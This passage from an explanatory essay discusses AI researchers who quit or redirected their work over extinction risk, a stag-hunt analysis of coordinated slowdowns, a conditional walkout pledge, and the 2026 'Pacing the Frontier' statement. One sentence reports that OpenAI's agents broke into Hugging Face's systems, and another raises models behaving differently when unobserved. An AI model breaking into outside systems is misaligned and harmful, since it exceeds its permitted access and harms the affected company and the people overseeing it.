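Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic, despite its efforts, still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. Stanciuc presents the two men as having judged the same reasoning differently, but their jobs also differed. Only Coxon would have had to give up his job to follow a rule against direct capabilities work.

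If Christiano's guesses are roughly right, losing one average researcher delays AI by minutes for each year they stay away. Coxon's posts probably mattered more than his absence from the lab. They reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. Few people who resign can expect that much attention, and the next to resign for the same reasons will probably get less.

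### People who changed what they worked on

Alex Irpan moved from robotics to the safety team at Google DeepMind in the summer of 2024. He gave several reasons, some unrelated to danger. After eight years in robotics, he wanted something new, and he expected software-only AI agents to become useful before robots did.

Irpan was also worried. Developers often train a system on a goal that differs from the one they have in mind, and catch the resulting mistakes by watching it closely. He doubted that this would work for systems that are better than people at the task or produce millions of outputs a second. He had once estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2%, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to one. That was enough for him, though it is far below Hubinger's figure.

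Irpan mostly gave reasons for doing safety research, not for refusing robotics. He knew that RLHF and scaling laws had come from people worried about safety and had helped produce more powerful models. He still thought that "aiming for safety while confused is better than not aiming at all". He also said the move might not be permanent.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, turned his research towards safety in 2023. Two years later he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. If it succeeds, that AI will be very capable, so Bengio is still building AI, though of a different kind. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and said his age was another reason.

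People also move back. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment. He left after about six months and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI developer.

### People who left safety jobs

Many of the best-known resignations, though, came from people who had been working on safety. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. He resigned after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and wrote in *The Atlantic* that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues" who found the current path unacceptable. According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted researchers to learn, before anyone builds much more capable models, how to ensure that models behave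 safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 with a similar complaint and joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

These departures don't directly slow AI. They may make a company less careful if the people who remain are less willing to object. Robinson and Leike could reasonably hope that their criticism would do more good than staying, but that depends on the criticism getting public attention. News stories often group them with Coxon as people who quit over safety, which makes the number of people who have stopped capabilities work look larger than it is.

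Any tally of public resignations would also undercount, because it would miss people who never apply to a frontier company or who quietly change teams. If the norm has any effect, it is probably mostly on people like these.

### What do other researchers think?

The alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey generally accepted side effects on capabilities, but they could still have opposed direct capabilities work. Other surveys have covered what people fear or what companies should do, so they provide less evidence of what respondents think an individual should do.

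The clearest agreement is on what companies should do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could stop together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The condition makes this easy to accept, because someone could agree and still train larger models until a test detects such capabilities.

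In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. So, at least in 2023, a norm against capabilities work couldn't rely on general agreement among researchers that AI was moving too fast.

People who specialise in safety disagree as well. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, five said that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Three thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause, and one was in favour of a pause. These numbers count only the people who raised a subject, so the other twelve didn't necessarily approve of the three companies. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample was probably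 less pessimistic than the field. All of these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which changed some people's minds.

### Why stopping together is different

When one researcher refuses to do capabilities work, the employer hires someone else and competitors carry on. A large group is much harder to replace, and if its members come from every leading company, no single company falls behind. If Christiano's guess about diminishing returns holds for larger changes, a year-long refusal by 10% of capabilities researchers would delay AI by about 11 days, and one by half of them would delay it by more than two months.

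But the members of such a group have to trust one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a classic prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. If that is right, even a sincere promise to slow down is no use unless someone can enforce it.

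Carlsmith thinks this makes the situation look harder than it may be. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You would rather live in a world led by your own country than by your rival, and you would rank the world that follows if neither rushes somewhere in between.

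To see what each side should do, we can assign illustrative values to these worlds: 0 for extinction, 0.5 for a world led by your rival, 0.75 for the world in between and 1 for a world led by you. We assume that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the expected value to you.

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
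| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 |

You do better to rush if your rival rushes (0.35 versus 0.2) and to hold back if your rival holds back (0.675 versus 0.5). In the second case, you would hold back even without a treaty or any concern for your rival, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to your own risk of extinction, and leading the world isn't worth that much to you. If your rival sees the situation the same way, neither of you has a reason to start rushing once you are both holding back.

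Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. For each hunter, going after the stag makes sense only if the other is likely enough to join. With the values in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will. Carlsmith points out that pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling. If each country assumes that the other will certainly rush, both will rush, even though both would have been content to wait.

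In some versions of the game, holding back is best whatever the other side does. Suppose the risk is 80% when both sides rush, higher than when only one does, because either project could go wrong. Rushing against a rival who rushes is then worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 you get by holding back.

### What breaks the example?

The argument depends on both sides believing in the danger. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% in every case would rush even if the other side held back, since 0.99 is more than 0.74. With the values in the table, that person does no better when both sides hold back than when both rush, so they have no reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith regards a situation with such a player as worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone at least wants the agreement.

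Someone who believes in the danger may still care too much about winning to hold back. With Carlsmith's probabilities, when a rival holds back, doing the same is your best response only if an outcome between winning and losing is worth at least 56% as much to you as a world you lead. A government that expects to lose nearly everything it values unless it comes first won't meet that condition.

The more rivals there are, the harder it is to stay confident that all of them will hold back. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 33%. You could trust each rival more than the two-country example requires and still conclude that you should rush. A country or company that holds back also needs to be able to tell whether the others are doing the same, which is difficult when the most advanced models are inside private data centres.

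Individual researchers face a similar choice, with more ordinary stakes. A researcher who walks out alone loses their job and delays AI by minutes. Walking out with thousands of others might achieve something, and would make it harder for employers to punish anyone. So a researcher might sincerely want to join a large walkout and still be right not to start one.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

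A proposal published in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, describes a pledge meant to remove the risk of going first. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months, but the promise would take effect only once at least *N* employees of each frontier company had made it. The starting list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

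Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. They would sign with their real names, which a website would keep secret until every company had reached *N*. Until then, the site would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Before building the site, the author wanted to ask employees whether any version of the pledge would appeal to them, and if not, why not.

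The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to stop working towards mirror life, which would be organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. They had pioneered the research, and they stopped because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. But they didn't have to give up a product that was already earning their employers billions of dollars.

Employers could dismiss people who walked out. Many researchers at American companies come from abroad, and those on an H-1B visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Someone dismissed on the first day of a three-month stoppage would reach that deadline before the stoppage ended. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing their jobs, and the author wasn't sure whether the pledge would be worthwhile if they didn't join.

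It would also be hard to check that signatories work where they say they do. The obvious method is to message a work address, but the employer may be able to read the message, and the author concluded that there is probably no way to do this without any risk. A leak would expose people who had risked their careers, even if the stoppage never began. If the pledge did take effect, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a signatory who stayed at work was doing only safety research.

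The requirement that every company reach *N* is meant to reassure people that their rivals will stop too, but it lets any one company block the plan. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the pledge would take effect only 21% of the time. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise that to 33%, but signatories would have to accept that Chinese developers would carry on.

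A small *N* would make success more likely but the stoppage less effective. Suppose *N* is 50 and *K* is three, so that 350 people stop for three months. If they are average members of a field of 10,000, Christiano's guess implies they would delay AI by about a day. The stoppage would have to include many more people, or unusually important ones, to give safety researchers useful extra time.

The author expected much of the pledge's benefit to come from the signal it sends. Signing an open letter risks little, so a promise to risk one's job is stronger evidence of fear. Even a failed pledge might help, by showing governments that they can't rely on the industry's employees to stop it. But it could just as easily persuade them that the employees weren't very worried.

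One commenter doubted that researchers still had enough leverage for a walkout to matter, since progress might depend more on computing power and data than on them. The commenter also estimated that less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need support from people at companies such as xAI. The author thought that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that this might not last. A few weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Writing code isn't the same as deciding what to try next, but each task AI takes over makes a strike by researchers less disruptive for their employers.

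### What did "Pacing the Frontier" ask for?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and said that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to pace this progress deliberately.

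The signatories requested nothing else. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. The signatories also didn't promise to stop or change their own work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one.

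A GitHub user copied the list that day, and the copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the statement in early August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Irpan, Carlsmith and Hubinger also signed, as did Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

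Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed too. He wrote that Claude was doing more of his team's work every month, and that it seemed prudent to have a way of slowing down. Joseph and Coxon signed the same statement while working on the same stage of training, but only one of them concluded that he should stop. The statement is compatible with both decisions, which helps explain why so many people could sign it.

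Their comments show how much they disagreed about everything else. One member of OpenAI's pretraining staff feared every future he could foresee unless a slowdown was negotiated soon. An Anthropic employee didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI could do more harm than good, but wanted someone to plan it properly in case it happened anyway. Others worried that a slowdown would concentrate power or end the United States' lead.

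The list also suggests that the conditional pledge would be far from taking effect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta account for all but 18 of the 1,134 signatures, so xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek supplied at most 18 between them. The comparison is unfair to the Chinese companies, whose employees had little reason to petition the American government. But if a statement that required no sacrifice attracted so few people at xAI, a pledge to stop work probably wouldn't attract 50 there.

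The statement may be more useful for building the confidence that a stag hunt requires. Schulman said he signed because the statement helped make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it and knows that the others do too. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at all the companies can see that the others also want to slow down. Before July, an employee who feared the race could only guess how many people at rival companies felt the same.

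### What followed the letter?

The companies' leaders mostly welcomed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. His support makes government action more likely, but it also suggests that the statement contained no demands the companies would find painful. Altman said separately that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A company can evidently stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, at least after an alarming enough incident.

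The Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would hold the United States back against China. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported signs that this position might be softening, now that AI models can find and exploit real security flaws. Amodei had suggested an agency that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Such an agency could delay a model's sale, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one, which was the danger the signatories had described.

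In early September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further than the signatories had. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI and to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capabilities. This would apply differential technological development to a whole industry.

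Companies that agree to slow down together may violate competition law, which normally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, mentioned this obstacle when she signed "Pacing the Frontier". The companies would also need a way to catch cheating. Their own employees could help, because a large training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it, and those people could refuse to take part or tell someone outside.
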